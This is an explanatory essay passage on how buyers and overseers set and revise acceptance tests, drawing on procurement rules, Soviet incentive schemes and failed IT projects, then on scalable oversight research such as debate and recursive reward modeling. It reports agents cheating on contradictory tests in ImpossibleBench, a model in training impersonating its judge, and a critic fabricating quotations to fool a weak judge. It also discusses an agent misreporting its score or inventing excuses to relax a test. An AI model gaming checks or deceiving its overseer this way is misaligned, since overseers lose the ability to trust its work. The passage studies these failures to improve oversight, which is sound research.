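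If the agency had written a plan for monitoring phone calls before it saw these bids, the plan would have been a poor fit for the third bidder's idea. The main reason to ask bidders to propose the plan is that the agency doesn't know the solution until somebody offers it, and a plan written before then can limit what bidders offer.

Competition also gives bidders a reason to propose good standards. The agency sees all the proposals before it chooses a supplier, so it can count a weak standard against the bidder. An agent working alone for the shop owner has no rival. The owner could ask three agents to each propose a test and give the job to the one with the best proposal, but three copies of the same model might all leave out the couples.

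This works only if the agency weighs the proposed standards when it compares bids. If it chooses on price alone, a bidder does better by proposing an easy standard, which costs less to meet. The rules require agencies to evaluate proposed standards, but they aren't evidence that agencies do it well. To find out, somebody would have to compare similar services bought under supplier-proposed and agency-written standards.

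The agency also has to check that the agreed work statement and standards cover everything in its statement of objectives. Under Part 37 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the statement of objectives guides the bidder's draft but doesn't become part of the contract. If the objectives mention polite service but the agreed documents don't, the agency may have trouble insisting on it later.

### What the rewrite changed

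An executive order in April 2025 started a rewrite of the whole FAR. According to Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026), the FAR Council, which is responsible for the rulebook, first issued interim texts and then began turning them into formal rules. The council proposed the new Part 37 in June 2026. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), virtually all agencies had adopted the interim texts by late September, but the council had not said when it would issue final rules.

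The official regulation of March 2026 still contained the older text of *37.604 Quality assurance surveillance plans*, so the two versions coexisted. They differ in what they require of an agency when bidders propose standards.

| | Older text of the FAR | Interim text of Part 37 |
|---|---|---|
| May bidders propose performance standards? | Yes | Yes |
| What must the agency do with them? | Evaluate whether they meet its needs | Evaluate them, identify how to assess performance, and put the accepted standards and the methods in the contract |
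| May the agency require bidders to propose a surveillance plan? | Yes | The text no longer mentions this option |

The older rules already called for a method of assessment, but the interim text makes it clearer that the agency must identify one when a bidder proposes the standards. A bidder can therefore propose the measure and the pass mark, while the agency is responsible for the evidence.

For the help desk, the bidder might propose to fix 85% of problems within four hours. The agency could check this by counting the problems that the supplier's records list as fixed, or by asking 50 employees each month whether their computers now work. If the supplier marks problems as fixed too early, only asking employees would reveal it.

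Suppliers can still influence how the agency checks the supplier's work. Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul* allows a contracting officer, the official in charge of the contract, to authorize inspection methods that the supplier recommends, if the office responsible for the technical requirements approves them first. Deleting the sentence about bidders' surveillance plans from Part 37 therefore removed an explicit option but did not ban suggestions.

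### When the supplier runs the test

The government often relies on the supplier's tests because testing everything itself would be expensive. For commercial products, Part 46 normally requires agencies to rely on the supplier's existing quality system before delivery. For small purchases, they also rely on the supplier's inspection unless the contracting officer decides the government needs to do its own. The officer has to consider how the agency will use the product, how much a defect could cost, whether the supplier would replace bad work without a dispute, and how much a detailed inspection would cost.

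The shop owner could weigh the same things. She can rely more on the agent's tests if she keeps a copy of the old database, because mistakes are then easy to reverse. If the agent works on the only copy, she should check more of the work herself before letting it delete anything.

Part 46 also allows agencies to reduce their inspections to occasional checks when they repeatedly buy the same item from a manufacturer with a history of defect-free work. This rule is harder to apply to AI agents. An agent may have cleaned 50 databases without a mistake, but that record is weaker evidence of how it will do the next job if the company behind the agent has just replaced the model.

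For manufactured goods, the government can require first-article testing, which checks an early example before the supplier makes the rest. If an agency orders 10,000 helmets and the straps are too weak, it is much cheaper to find this in the first five. The FAR has two standard clauses for this, 52.209-3 and 52.209-4. In their traditional wording, they work as follows:

| | Contractor testing (52.209-3) | Government testing (52.209-4) |
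|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test? | Supplier | Government |
| What does the supplier send? | A test report | The items to be tested |
| What can the government observe? | It may watch the supplier's tests | It performs the tests itself |
| Who approves the result? | Contracting officer | Contracting officer |

The contract sets the requirements in both cases, so letting the supplier run the test doesn't let it choose an easier one. But a report is weaker evidence than the helmet itself, especially if nobody from the government watched the test. Under Part 46, the government may run some tests alone, such as ballistic testing of ammunition, because suppliers often don't have the equipment.

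The shop owner could have the agent clean 200 customer records before it works on the other 20,000. She could check them by hand and correct any misunderstanding. Approving them wouldn't show that the rest will be good, since the first 200 might not include a couple with a shared address. The FAR clauses deal with a similar risk by keeping the supplier responsible for meeting the whole contract after the first article passes.

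A contract can also protect the buyer after acceptance. A warranty gives the government a stated period in which it can require the supplier to correct defects, so a false accept does less damage. The supplier normally charges for this, but Part 46 notes that the agency may save some of that money by inspecting less. A supplier that has to repair its own defective work gains less from proposing a weak test.

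An AI agent can't pay for a warranty, although the company that sells it could. The owner can get some of the same protection by keeping the old database for three months. If a customer complains about a missing order during that time, she can restore it from there.

The government sometimes accepts work that falls short, but if the defect is serious, the contracting officer has to get a price reduction or something else of value in return. A supplier that expects to lose money for missing a standard has a reason to propose a low one, unless the contract also rewards it for proposing a high one.

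### Paying a factory for an honest target

Soviet factory managers earned bonuses for meeting production targets, so they tried to convince planners that their factories could make very little. In 1971 the Soviet Union introduced a bonus scheme that let each factory choose its own target and paid it more for choosing a higher one. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), Weitzman worked out when a factory would choose honestly.

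The planners kept targets instead of paying for whatever each factory produced because they needed to know in advance how much to expect. If one factory made too few engines, a truck factory might have to stop, and extra engines were of little use without trucks to put them in.

The scheme has three steps:

1. The planners set a tentative target T, a tentative bonus B and three rates, α, β and γ.
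2. The factory announces its own target A. Its planned bonus becomes B + β(A − T), so it earns β more for each unit it adds to the target.
3. The factory produces y units. It earns α for each unit above its announced target and loses γ for each unit below it.

The final bonus is therefore

B + β(A − T) + α(y − A) if y is at least A

B + β(A − T) − γ(A − y) if y is less than A

For the scheme to work, the rates must satisfy

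0 < α < β < γ

The factory earns β for each unit it promises and delivers, and a smaller amount, α, for each unit beyond its promise. For each promised unit it fails to deliver, it loses γ, which is more than the β it gained by promising that unit. The Soviet instructions required α to be at least 30% below β and γ to be at least 30% above β.

Suppose the tentative target is 80 units, the tentative bonus is 800 rubles, and α, β and γ are 6, 10 and 14 rubles. The factory knows it can make exactly 100 units.

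| Announced target | Planned bonus | Adjustment after making 100 units | Final bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 800 | +120 for 20 extra units | 920 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 120 | 1,200 | −280 for 20 missing units | 920 |

The factory does best by announcing 100. It earns 10 rubles for every unit it makes above 80, whatever it announces, and loses 4 rubles for each unit by which its announcement was wrong. In general, it loses β − α for each unit it underestimated and γ − β for each unit it overestimated.

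The factory would still like a lower tentative target. If it persuades the planners to start at 70 instead of 80 with the same tentative bonus, it gets another 100 rubles whatever it does next. The scheme gets the factory to make an honest announcement, but the planners have to set the tentative target from their own information.

### When the factory isn't sure

A real factory doesn't know exactly how much it will produce, since machines break and deliveries arrive late. Suppose it is deciding whether to raise its target by one more unit, and the chance that it would still meet the target is p. If it does, it gains β − α, because the unit now counts as promised instead of extra. If it doesn't, it loses γ − β. It should keep raising the target until the two balance:

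p(β − α) = (1 − p)(γ − β)

Solving for p gives

p = (γ − β) / (γ − α)

With rates of 6, 10 and 14, this is 4/8, so the factory picks a target it has a 50% chance of meeting. The planners can ask for a more cautious or more ambitious target by changing the rates. The last column of the table assumes output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120 units.

| α | β | γ | Chance of meeting the target | Target the factory announces |
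|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 14 | 50% | 100 |
| 6 | 10 | 22 | 75% | 90 |
| 9 | 10 | 14 | 80% | 88 |
| 6 | 12 | 14 | 25% | 110 |

An honest target can therefore differ from the factory's best guess. A target of 90 in the second row means the factory expects to make at least 90 units three times out of four. The planners can interpret it correctly because they chose the rates. But if the manager dislikes risk, he will announce a lower target, and the planners may think the factory is less productive than it is.

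Working harder can also change the result. Suppose the factory can make up each missing unit with extra effort that its staff consider as bad as losing 12 rubles. That is less than the 14-ruble penalty, so they will always work hard enough to reach the target. Weitzman shows that the factory then chooses its target as if γ were 12. It announces about 107 units, which it has only a one-in-three chance of reaching without the extra effort.

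Weitzman recommends setting the rates by what the output is worth. β should reflect the value of a unit that the planners expected, α the value of an unexpected unit, and γ the damage from a missing one. For steel that many other factories need, γ should be high, which leads to cautious targets that the planners can rely on. He found no sign that Soviet planners had analyzed the rates this carefully. Some factories also seemed to have trouble understanding the scheme, and he thought it was too early to judge how well it worked in practice.

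He also suggested using the scheme for US contracts in which the government pays a supplier's costs. Suppose a company expects an experimental reactor to cost $100 million. Its fee falls by 20 cents for each dollar in its estimate, and by another 30 cents for each dollar it spends above the estimate. It gets back 10 cents for each dollar it spends below the estimate. If the company estimates $80 million, it gains $4 million from the low estimate and loses $6 million for the overrun. If it estimates $120 million, it loses $4 million and gets back only $2 million. Either way, it ends up $2 million worse off than if it had given its honest estimate of $100 million.

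An overseer could try the same formula when training an AI agent to predict its own scores, which the models in *AgentTime* overestimated. With rates of 6, 10 and 14, if an agent predicts 80 but scores 60, its reward would be 80 lower than if it had predicted 60. This might make the agent's predictions more useful to an overseer deciding whether to give it the job. The formula works only if the agent learns from the reward, so describing it to a model that has already been trained might do nothing.

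### When this year's output raises next year's target

Weitzman's calculation covers one period at a time. If planners use this year's output to set next year's target, a factory raises its own future target by producing more. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose the same factory can make 100 units every year for three years. In one arrangement, the planners fix the tentative target at 80 for all three years. In the other, each year's output becomes the next year's tentative target. The tentative bonus stays at 800 rubles, and the factory always announces what it will produce.

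| Output in years 1, 2 and 3 | Total bonus if the target stays at 80 | Total bonus if the target follows output |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 3,000 | 2,600 |
| 80, 80, 100 | 2,600 | 2,600 |

When the target follows output, the factory earns nothing for the 40 extra units it makes in the first two years. Making them takes effort, so it will probably hold back until the last year. Its announcements are perfectly accurate in both rows, so the planners could easily believe that the scheme was working.

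The Soviet scheme tried to avoid this by fixing the numbers for each five-year plan in advance. Weitzman thought this would reduce the problem, because a good year would not affect the target for some time. But he wasn't sure that planners would keep the numbers fixed, and factory managers near the end of one plan would still have reason to worry about the next.

Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied what happens when planners can't promise to keep the terms unchanged. In their model, some factories are more productive than others, but only the factory knows how productive it is. The planner sets terms for the first year, observes the output, then sets new terms for the second. If the planner learns that a factory is productive, the new terms only cover its costs. A productive factory can avoid this by producing as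 little in the first year as an unproductive one would.

Whether a productive factory pretends to be unproductive depends on what it loses now by pretending and what it gains later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pretending is worth 40 next year if all productive factories do it, because the planner then learns nothing from low output. If hardly any do it, pretending is worth 60, because low output convinces the planner that a factory is unproductive, and the planner then offers it more generous terms.

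| Cost of pretending this year | What productive factories do |
|---|---|
| 30 | All pretend to be unproductive |
| 50 | Some pretend and some don't |
| 70 | None pretend |

The planner can discourage pretending by paying a higher bonus per unit in the first year, so that a factory that holds back gives up more money. Freixas and colleagues find that in the simplest case the best first-year bonus is at least as high as it would be if there were no second year. In some cases the planner does better to set terms that unproductive factories can't afford to accept. A productive factory would then have to produce nothing to pass as unproductive, which is less tempting.

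Freixas and colleagues also find that the ratchet effect occurs under the Soviet scheme, even though factories announce their own targets. The planner would never do worse by committing to future terms. They suggest several reasons why this rarely happens: nobody may believe the promise, a new planner may not feel bound by it, and planning for every future situation takes a lot of work.

An AI agent that remembers nothing and has no stake in the next job has no reason to hold back on this one. The company that sells the agent might have a reason to limit it, if customers respond to every good result by demanding more for the same price. To remove that incentive, an overseer could agree on the pass mark for the next ten jobs in advance, but she would be stuck with a low mark if a much better model came out after the second job.

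### What the bonus scheme leaves to the overseer

The Soviet scheme lets the factory choose only the pass mark. The planners have already chosen the measure, such as the value of output or the profit rate, and Weitzman assumes that the mix of products stays the same. If the planners measure a nail factory's output by weight, the factory can announce 100 tons, deliver 100 tons of nails too big for most buyers, and still get the full bonus for an accurate promise.

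The shop owner would have the same trouble if she rewarded her agent for removing shared email addresses, because it could reach its announced target by merging couples' records. A better measure would be how many customers it handles correctly out of 50 she has checked by hand, including some couples.

If the agent also chose the measure, it could, like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, pick one on which bad work scores well. It could then predict that score honestly, and the bonus formula would reward the accurate prediction.

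The owner also has to collect the result herself. In the factory example, a factory that announces 120 units and makes 100 earns 920 rubles, but it earns 1,200 if it gets away with reporting 120. An agent that can write its own score into a log could misreport its result in the same way. The owner can let the agent announce that it will get 45 of the 50 customers right, as long as she keeps the list of customers secret and checks the finished database against it.

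## Changing the test after work has begun

The shop owner's agent has merged most of the duplicates, but 14 pairs of rows still share an email address. It looks closer and finds that nine of the pairs are couples. The owner's test allows no shared addresses, so the agent can pass only by merging different customers. The test is wrong, and the agent is the first to know because nobody else has studied those rows.

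The agent also has the most to gain from saying so. The other five pairs are real duplicates that it couldn't match with confidence. If it tells the owner that all 14 are couples and she drops the rule, the agent passes without finishing the job. An honest agent and one making excuses would send her much the same message.

If the owner refuses all changes, she is stuck with any faults in the test that the work reveals, but if she grants every request, the agent is choosing the test after all. Approving the test before work starts doesn't avoid this problem, because some faults appear only during the work.

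### When an agent can't honestly pass

The benchmark *ImpossibleBench* (2025) puts coding agents in this position by altering ordinary coding tasks so that the tests contradict the specification. Any agent that passes must therefore have cheated. The leading models of the time often cheated, and stronger models generally did so more.

That pattern may no longer hold, since GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, cheated least in Gray Swan's scenarios. But those results don't show how the model would handle a contradictory test.

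An agent that can only pass or fail gains nothing by being honest about a faulty test. In training, an agent that follows the specification and fails gets the same zero as one that did nothing. The overseer can add a third option, which is to stop and report the conflict. The shop's agent could then send the owner the nine couples and ask whether they should count as duplicates.

The option to report a faulty test needs some protection against misuse. Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1 and any report of a faulty test earns 0.5. An agent with a 30% chance of solving a hard task honestly would expect a higher reward from calling the test faulty. The overseer should therefore reward only reports that turn out to be right. If she has a reference solution, she can run the disputed test on it. If she doesn't, somebody who understands the request has to check the test against the request.

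### The FBI's Virtual Case File

In 2001 the FBI hired the company SAIC to modernize its investigation software. After the September 11 attacks, the FBI dropped the original plan and asked for a new system, the Virtual Case File, to replace its paper case files. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005) describes requirements that were poorly defined and kept changing. One project manager estimated that the scope of the whole modernization program, which also included computers and networks, had grown by about 80%.

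The contract didn't say how the FBI would decide whether to accept the software. According to the House Appropriations Committee's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of Virtual Case File* (2005), FBI officials declined to write formal acceptance criteria, and one official summed up the bureau's attitude as "I'll know it when I see it." An SAIC executive made the same complaint in testimony quoted in Washington Technology's *FBI faces difficult choices* (2005), saying that FBI agents would look at the product, reject it and demand more design changes.

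SAIC delivered the first version in December 2003, and the FBI didn't accept it. FEDSIM, the government office that managed the contract for the FBI, sent SAIC a list of 17 deficiencies. One was that users couldn't search for people by specialty and job title, and another was that a field labeled "State" should have read "State/Province/Territory." SAIC replied that some of the deficiencies were new requirements, not faults in its work.

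FEDSIM divided the 17 deficiencies into 65 issues and ruled that 20 were changed requirements and the other 45 were faults for SAIC to fix. FEDSIM managed the contract for the buyer and had sent the list, so it was hardly neutral, but it still decided almost a third of the issues in the supplier's favor.

The count doesn't show how much work each issue involved, because renaming a field counts the same as rebuilding a feature. SAIC's later cost estimate is more informative. SAIC asked for about $56.5 million to complete the first delivery, of which only $4.7 million, or about 8%, was for changes.

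The two sides also disagreed about whether the December delivery was supposed to be finished. A 2002 contract change had set that month as the date for a system ready to use. Another, in September 2003, listed the length of the work as "TBD" (to be determined) years. SAIC concluded from this and from its conversations with FBI officials that it owed only an evaluation copy. FEDSIM called the wording an administrative error and held SAIC to the original date. But one FBI official told the House Appropriations Committee's investigators that the bureau had accepted that it would get an evaluation copy. FBI officials had been agreeing to changes with SAIC without telling the contracting officer, so there was no reliable record to settle the argument.

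Refusing all changes wouldn't have saved the project. After the attacks, the FBI decided that the original plan, which was mainly to put a web interface on old software, wouldn't serve the bureau well in the long run. A spying case inside the bureau also created new security requirements. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that such changes would have done less damage if the contracts had included full requirements and firm milestones. A clear starting point would at least have let both sides see what each change added.

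FBI staff told the Inspector General that the 17 deficiencies had been corrected by March 7, 2004. That month, the bureau ran several imaginary investigations through the system from start to finish and found about 400 problems. It didn't share them with SAIC because it didn't want the company to think the list was complete. An overseer has good reason to hide a test while the agent is working, but if she also hides the failures after rejecting the work, the agent can't fix them or point out that some are new requirements.

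The FBI canceled the Virtual Case File in March 2005. It had committed $170 million to this part of the program, although it estimated that about $50 million had gone to equipment and services it could reuse. Before canceling, it had SAIC deliver one small part, which let staff submit documents electronically for approval. The House investigators report that it was considered a complete success, partly because of sound requirements and suitable milestones. This part was also the most mature in the software, so comparing it with the rest is only suggestive.

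### Queensland Health's payroll

Unlike the FBI, the Australian state of Queensland had a clear written standard for the new payroll system that IBM was building for its health department. Under the test plan, the system could leave its final phase of user testing only when all Severity 1 and Severity 2 defects had been resolved. Severity 1 defects stop the whole application or one of its functions from working. Severity 2 defects are major faults, including incorrect pay, and Severity 3 defects are minor faults that staff can work around.

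The Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry (2013) describes how the project relaxed this standard and others:

| Date | Standard | What the project did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | Two payroll runs should finish within 8 and 6 hours | The runs took 8 hours 34 minutes and more than 10 hours, and a committee agreed that the system had passed "half" of the test |
| May 2009 | Testers rate each defect by severity | The project board decided to disregard the ratings and ask only whether a problem had to be solved before launch |
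| July 2009 | No Severity 1 or 2 defects before the next phase, "or as determined by the Project Board" | The parties moved a number of Severity 2 defects to Severity 3 |
| September 2009 | No unresolved Severity 1 or 2 defects on entering the last phase | The system entered with 11 Severity 2 defects |
| December 2009 | All Severity 1 and 2 defects resolved before leaving the last phase | A contract change required only a plan for managing Severity 2 defects, and declared that the system had passed |

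The December 2009 change came after IBM gave notice that it couldn't meet the deadline because of the rule on Severity 2 defects. IBM blamed other parties' unresolved faults, disagreements about ratings and the time needed for retesting. These could all be fair reasons to change a test. But as part of the change, the system was also declared to have passed, and 26 known Severity 1 and 2 defects remained in January.

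David Manfield, an expert who gave evidence to the inquiry, considered changing a rating generally acceptable if the project documents the reason and the board considers it. For example, staff might find a workaround that makes a fault less urgent. But he added that "in the end there is still a defect which has to be fixed." The July 2009 briefing recorded no justification beyond the parties' agreement. One of the officials who wrote it told the inquiry that he had been satisfied because a working group had assessed the defects.

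An outside testing firm, KJ Ross, had reported 2,422 defects over four phases of user testing, though about a fifth to a quarter were duplicates or false alarms. The firm's test manager, Brett Cowan, warned in January 2010 that the state could either delay the launch for a full system test or accept that many problems would appear afterwards. The state launched the system on March 14. The system failed to pay many staff and paid even more of them the wrong amount. About 1,000 employees then had to process data by hand to produce each fortnight's pay, and the inquiry cites an estimated cost of A$1.2 billion over the following eight years.

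The inquiry found that the system would never have launched in that state if the project had kept to its testing standards. But the original list of requirements was incomplete, and the health department told Cowan not to use IBM's version of it. He tested instead whether the system paid people correctly in realistic cases, which caught many pay faults that testing only the listed requirements would have missed. The project was therefore right to change what it measured, but it should not have lowered the pass mark.

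The December change also had the overseer's approval, because the state signed it. State officials were under nearly as much pressure as IBM. The supplier of the old payroll system had stopped supporting it in 2008, and the officials feared it would fail and leave about 70,000 people unpaid. A delay would also have cost an estimated A$1 million a month. One senior official admitted that the desire to finish and the project's political history made the state more likely to agree to IBM's requests for changes.

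If the old system really had been about to collapse, launching a faulty replacement might have been the better choice. The state could have done that without changing the test, by recording that the replacement had failed, listing its faults and approving the launch as an exception. Everyone would then have known how bad the replacement was, and the officials would have had to explain why launching it was still safer than waiting.

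### When the standard should fall

There is one good reason to lower a pass mark when the evidence looks bad, which is to keep an agent that pays for its own testing from giving up too early. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the overseer prevents this by committing to a more lenient fixed standard. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) shows that the overseer can do better with a standard that falls when the evidence looks bad.

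His main example is also drug approval. The regulator announces the rule in advance, and at first the standard stays fixed. If the evidence gets bad enough that the company is about to quit, the regulator lowers the standard just enough to keep it testing, and does so again each time the evidence reaches a new low. The standard stays where it is if the evidence then improves. If the evidence gets too bad, the regulator stops lowering the standard and lets the company quit.

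A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose half of an agent's 1,000 jobs are good. Good work passes each check two-thirds of the time and bad work one-third, so every pass doubles the odds that a job is good and every failure halves them. Each check costs the agent 4% of its fee for an accepted job and costs the overseer nothing. The overseer considers a false accept as bad as a false reject.

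The best fixed standard is then about 94% confidence. Under it, the agent gives up on a job when confidence falls to 20%. Suppose the overseer instead promises to lower the standard to 80% for any job that falls to 20%. The agent then keeps testing until confidence falls to about 11%. The overseer lets it stop there, because to keep it going she would have to accept work that was as likely to be bad as good.

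| Standard | Good jobs accepted | Bad jobs accepted | Decisions the overseer gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 94% | 381 | 24 | 857 |
| Starts at 94%, falls to 80% | 442 | 39 | 903 |

At the lower standard, the overseer accepts 61 more good jobs and 15 more bad ones. About one in five of these additional jobs is bad, compared with about one in 17 of those accepted at the original standard. McClellan similarly predicts more wrong approvals among projects that took a long time to pass.

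In this model, the overseer lowers the standard to get more testing, whereas in Queensland the lower standard let the system leave testing, and nobody ran the full system test that Cowan had proposed. The model's overseer also decides in advance how far the standard can fall, and she never accepts work she would rather reject. The result therefore doesn't justify lowering a pass mark just because a supplier has missed it.

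It also matters less for an AI agent whose computing the overseer pays for, since she can simply tell it to keep testing.

McClellan also considers an agent that knows more about its work than the overseer does. The overseer can offer a fast track, with a lower standard at the start that jumps up if the evidence falls to a set point. An agent with good reason to be confident will take the offer, while one that doubts its work has less reason to exaggerate because it is more likely to face the stricter standard.

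### Three rules for changes

An overseer can forbid changes, keep the power to make them for herself, or let the agent propose them. In the shop, the three rules would work like this:

| Rule | What happens to the nine couples | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | The agent merges them or fails | The test rejects good work and rewards cheating |
| Only the owner changes the test | She amends it if she notices them | She may never find out, or may keep adding demands |
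| The agent proposes a change, gives a recorded reason and waits for a fresh approval | The agent shows her the couples and she decides | She may approve an excuse |

Forbidding changes makes the most sense when the overseer is comparing many agents, because they all need to take the same test. She can still repair the test between rounds, as Dan and colleagues did with SWE-bench Pro, and then run every agent again.

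If only the overseer can change the test, the agent can't negotiate an easier one. But she has to find the test's faults herself, and the agent has no protection against growing demands. SAIC's complaint about the FBI shows how this can look to a supplier. The overseer should therefore also record her own changes and allow more time or money if they add work. Otherwise the two sides may argue over which failures are due to faults in the work and which are due to new requirements.

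For most single jobs, letting the agent propose changes is the best of the three options because it uses what the agent learns during the work. The agent should propose a general rule and include evidence that the overseer can check. "Ignore these 14 pairs" would let the agent pass the test regardless of what the rows contain. The overseer could judge a rule such as "People with different birthdays are different customers" and look up a few of the birthdays herself.

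She should then run both the old test and the new one on the current work. Under the old test, all 14 pairs fail. Under the birthday rule, the nine couples pass and the five real duplicates still fail, so the agent has more to do. If a proposed change had turned every failure into a pass, she would have more reason to suspect that the agent was making an excuse. As with any test the agent proposes, she should also try the new one on a database she knows is bad.

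The Queensland case shows that a recorded change with two signatures isn't enough if both sides badly want to finish. Any change that lowers the pass mark should need approval from someone who isn't responsible for the deadline. On a large project, that could be an outside tester like Cowan who can refuse the change as well as warn against it. The shop owner has no such person, but she can decide before work starts which mistakes she will never accept, such as a lost order, and refuse any change that would allow one.

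Waiting for approval takes time, so both sides are tempted to skip the approval step. The agent can reduce the delay by setting the disputed rows aside, finishing the rest, and then sending the owner all its questions about the disputed rows at once.

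## When the overseer cannot judge the work or the test

Suppose the shop owner's company has grown to 300 shops and four million customer records. Her agent proposes a test that uses a statistical model to estimate whether two records belong to the same person. The work would count as done when the estimated rate of wrong merges is below one in 10,000. This could be a far better test than any she would think of, but she can't tell whether the model is accurate, so her approval is little evidence that the test is sound.

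The more an agent knows that its overseer doesn't, the more useful its proposed test could be, but the less reliable her approval of it is. If she refuses every test she doesn't understand, she is left with tests like the shared email address.

Researchers have studied a similar problem in consultancy, where one adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and a judge who knows less decides whether to believe it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found in an experiment that judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers, which made the judges less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that when people played the adviser, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An agent that drafts a test and argues for it is in much the same position as these advisers.

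There are several proposals for getting better judgments from a weak overseer:

| Proposal | Who states the criterion | Who applies it | What the overseer must still be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modeling: each agent helps people judge the next one | Overseer, through her verdicts | A model that learns from her verdicts | Judge the work with an agent's help |
| Debate: two AI systems argue in front of a judge | Overseer, who sets the question | The judge, either a person or a weaker model | Tell a real flaw from an invented one |
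| Prover-verifier training: a model learns to write answers that a weaker model can check | Whoever supplies the known answers | A small model | Supply problems with known answers |
| MONA: an agent earns reward for steps that seem useful in advance | Overseer | Overseer, or a model acting for her | Judge one step without seeing where it leads |
| Inspecting agent: a separate agent checks a project against its specification | The inspecting agent, based on the overseer's specification | The inspecting agent | Write the specification and check some of the verdicts |

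### Using one agent to help judge the next

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts with a simpler method. A person gives feedback on an agent's work, a second model learns from that feedback to score work, and the agent trains on the scores. The person never has to write down the criterion.

This works only if judging is easier than doing. Leike and colleagues assume that it is for many tasks, but note that yes-or-no questions can be an exception, because checking the answer may take as much work as finding it. They propose asking for an explanation too, since checking an explanation is usually easier than producing one.

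One proposal for work that people can't judge alone is to repeat the process. *AI Alignment* (2023) explains that the first agent learns from human feedback alone, then helps to provide the feedback for the next. The shop owner could train one agent to find suspicious merges and show her both records from each. Her verdicts would then train the agent that does the merging. But if the first agent never showed her a couple's records, she would never correct the second agent for merging them.

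In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can judge work this way. They did not test what happens when those verdicts are used to train the next agent. They gave graduates hard multiple-choice questions from Chinese school mathematics exams and varied how much help they got from the model Qwen2.5-72B.

| What people saw | People's accuracy | Accuracy of the newest AI material they saw |
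|---|---|---|
| The question | 43.75% | – |
| Two AI answers as well | 68.75% | 63.28% |
| Two AI critiques of those answers as well | 70.31% | 61.72% |
| Two AI critiques of the critiques as well | 65.62% | 64.06% |

Seeing the AI's answers helped people a lot, and they ended up more accurate than the AI. The first set of critiques added only 1.56 percentage points, or one question in 64, and the second set lowered accuracy. The AI's critiques were no better than its answers, which may be why adding them helped so little.

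On easier questions where people wrote the answers and critiques themselves, accuracy rose at every level, from 66% to 94%. But a majority vote among seven independent answers reached 86%, so much of that gain could come from having more people work on the problem. One level of AI help looks useful, but there is little evidence yet that a long chain would be.

### Debate in front of a weaker judge

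Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The judge doesn't have to find the flaws in either argument, because each side has a reason to point out the other's. In the shop, one agent could defend the statistical test while another earns a reward for finding two customers it would wrongly merge. The owner, who can't evaluate the model, could then phone both customers to check that they are different people.

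Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate in five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

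Guessing would be right half the time, so the judges were still often wrong. They started below 50% partly because the researchers wanted about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% under weighted voting.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges with assigned personas were more accurate than human judges after debates about COVID-19 (78.5% against 70.1%). An overseer should therefore test a model on similar questions before assuming it can replace a human judge.

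*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps an AI judge. One model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. The critic helped in three of five pairings, where it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge mostly treated its claims as testimony.

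Where debate helped, the false accept rate fell by 7 to 10 points and the false reject rate hardly changed. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, so an overseer could get most of the benefit from a single critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, the overseer can still ask whether it is better than the judge and whether the judge will check its claims.

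### Training with a critic

Training is a harder test of debate because a model can learn what fools the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The model in training wrote both the solutions and critiques arguing that the solutions were wrong.

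The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it accepted a solution six times, the solution received 0.75 and the critique received 0.25. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. More importantly, accuracy with the critic held up as training continued, whereas with the judge alone it peaked and then fell. An overseer who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training, so she needs a method that doesn't lose accuracy if she trains too long.

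Without the critic, the model learned to add comments impersonating the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With the critic, such comments didn't become common.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 150 words, which stopped this tactic but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. One set of instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because it received more reward when the judge rejected them.

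When the researchers made the judge even weaker, the critic made up quotations from the solution and the judge often accepted them as real. Letting the solver reply helped in this case, so replies may be useful when the judge can't check a critique itself.

Even the standard judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own, much more than the shop owner can do with four million records.

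### Training a model to write checkable answers

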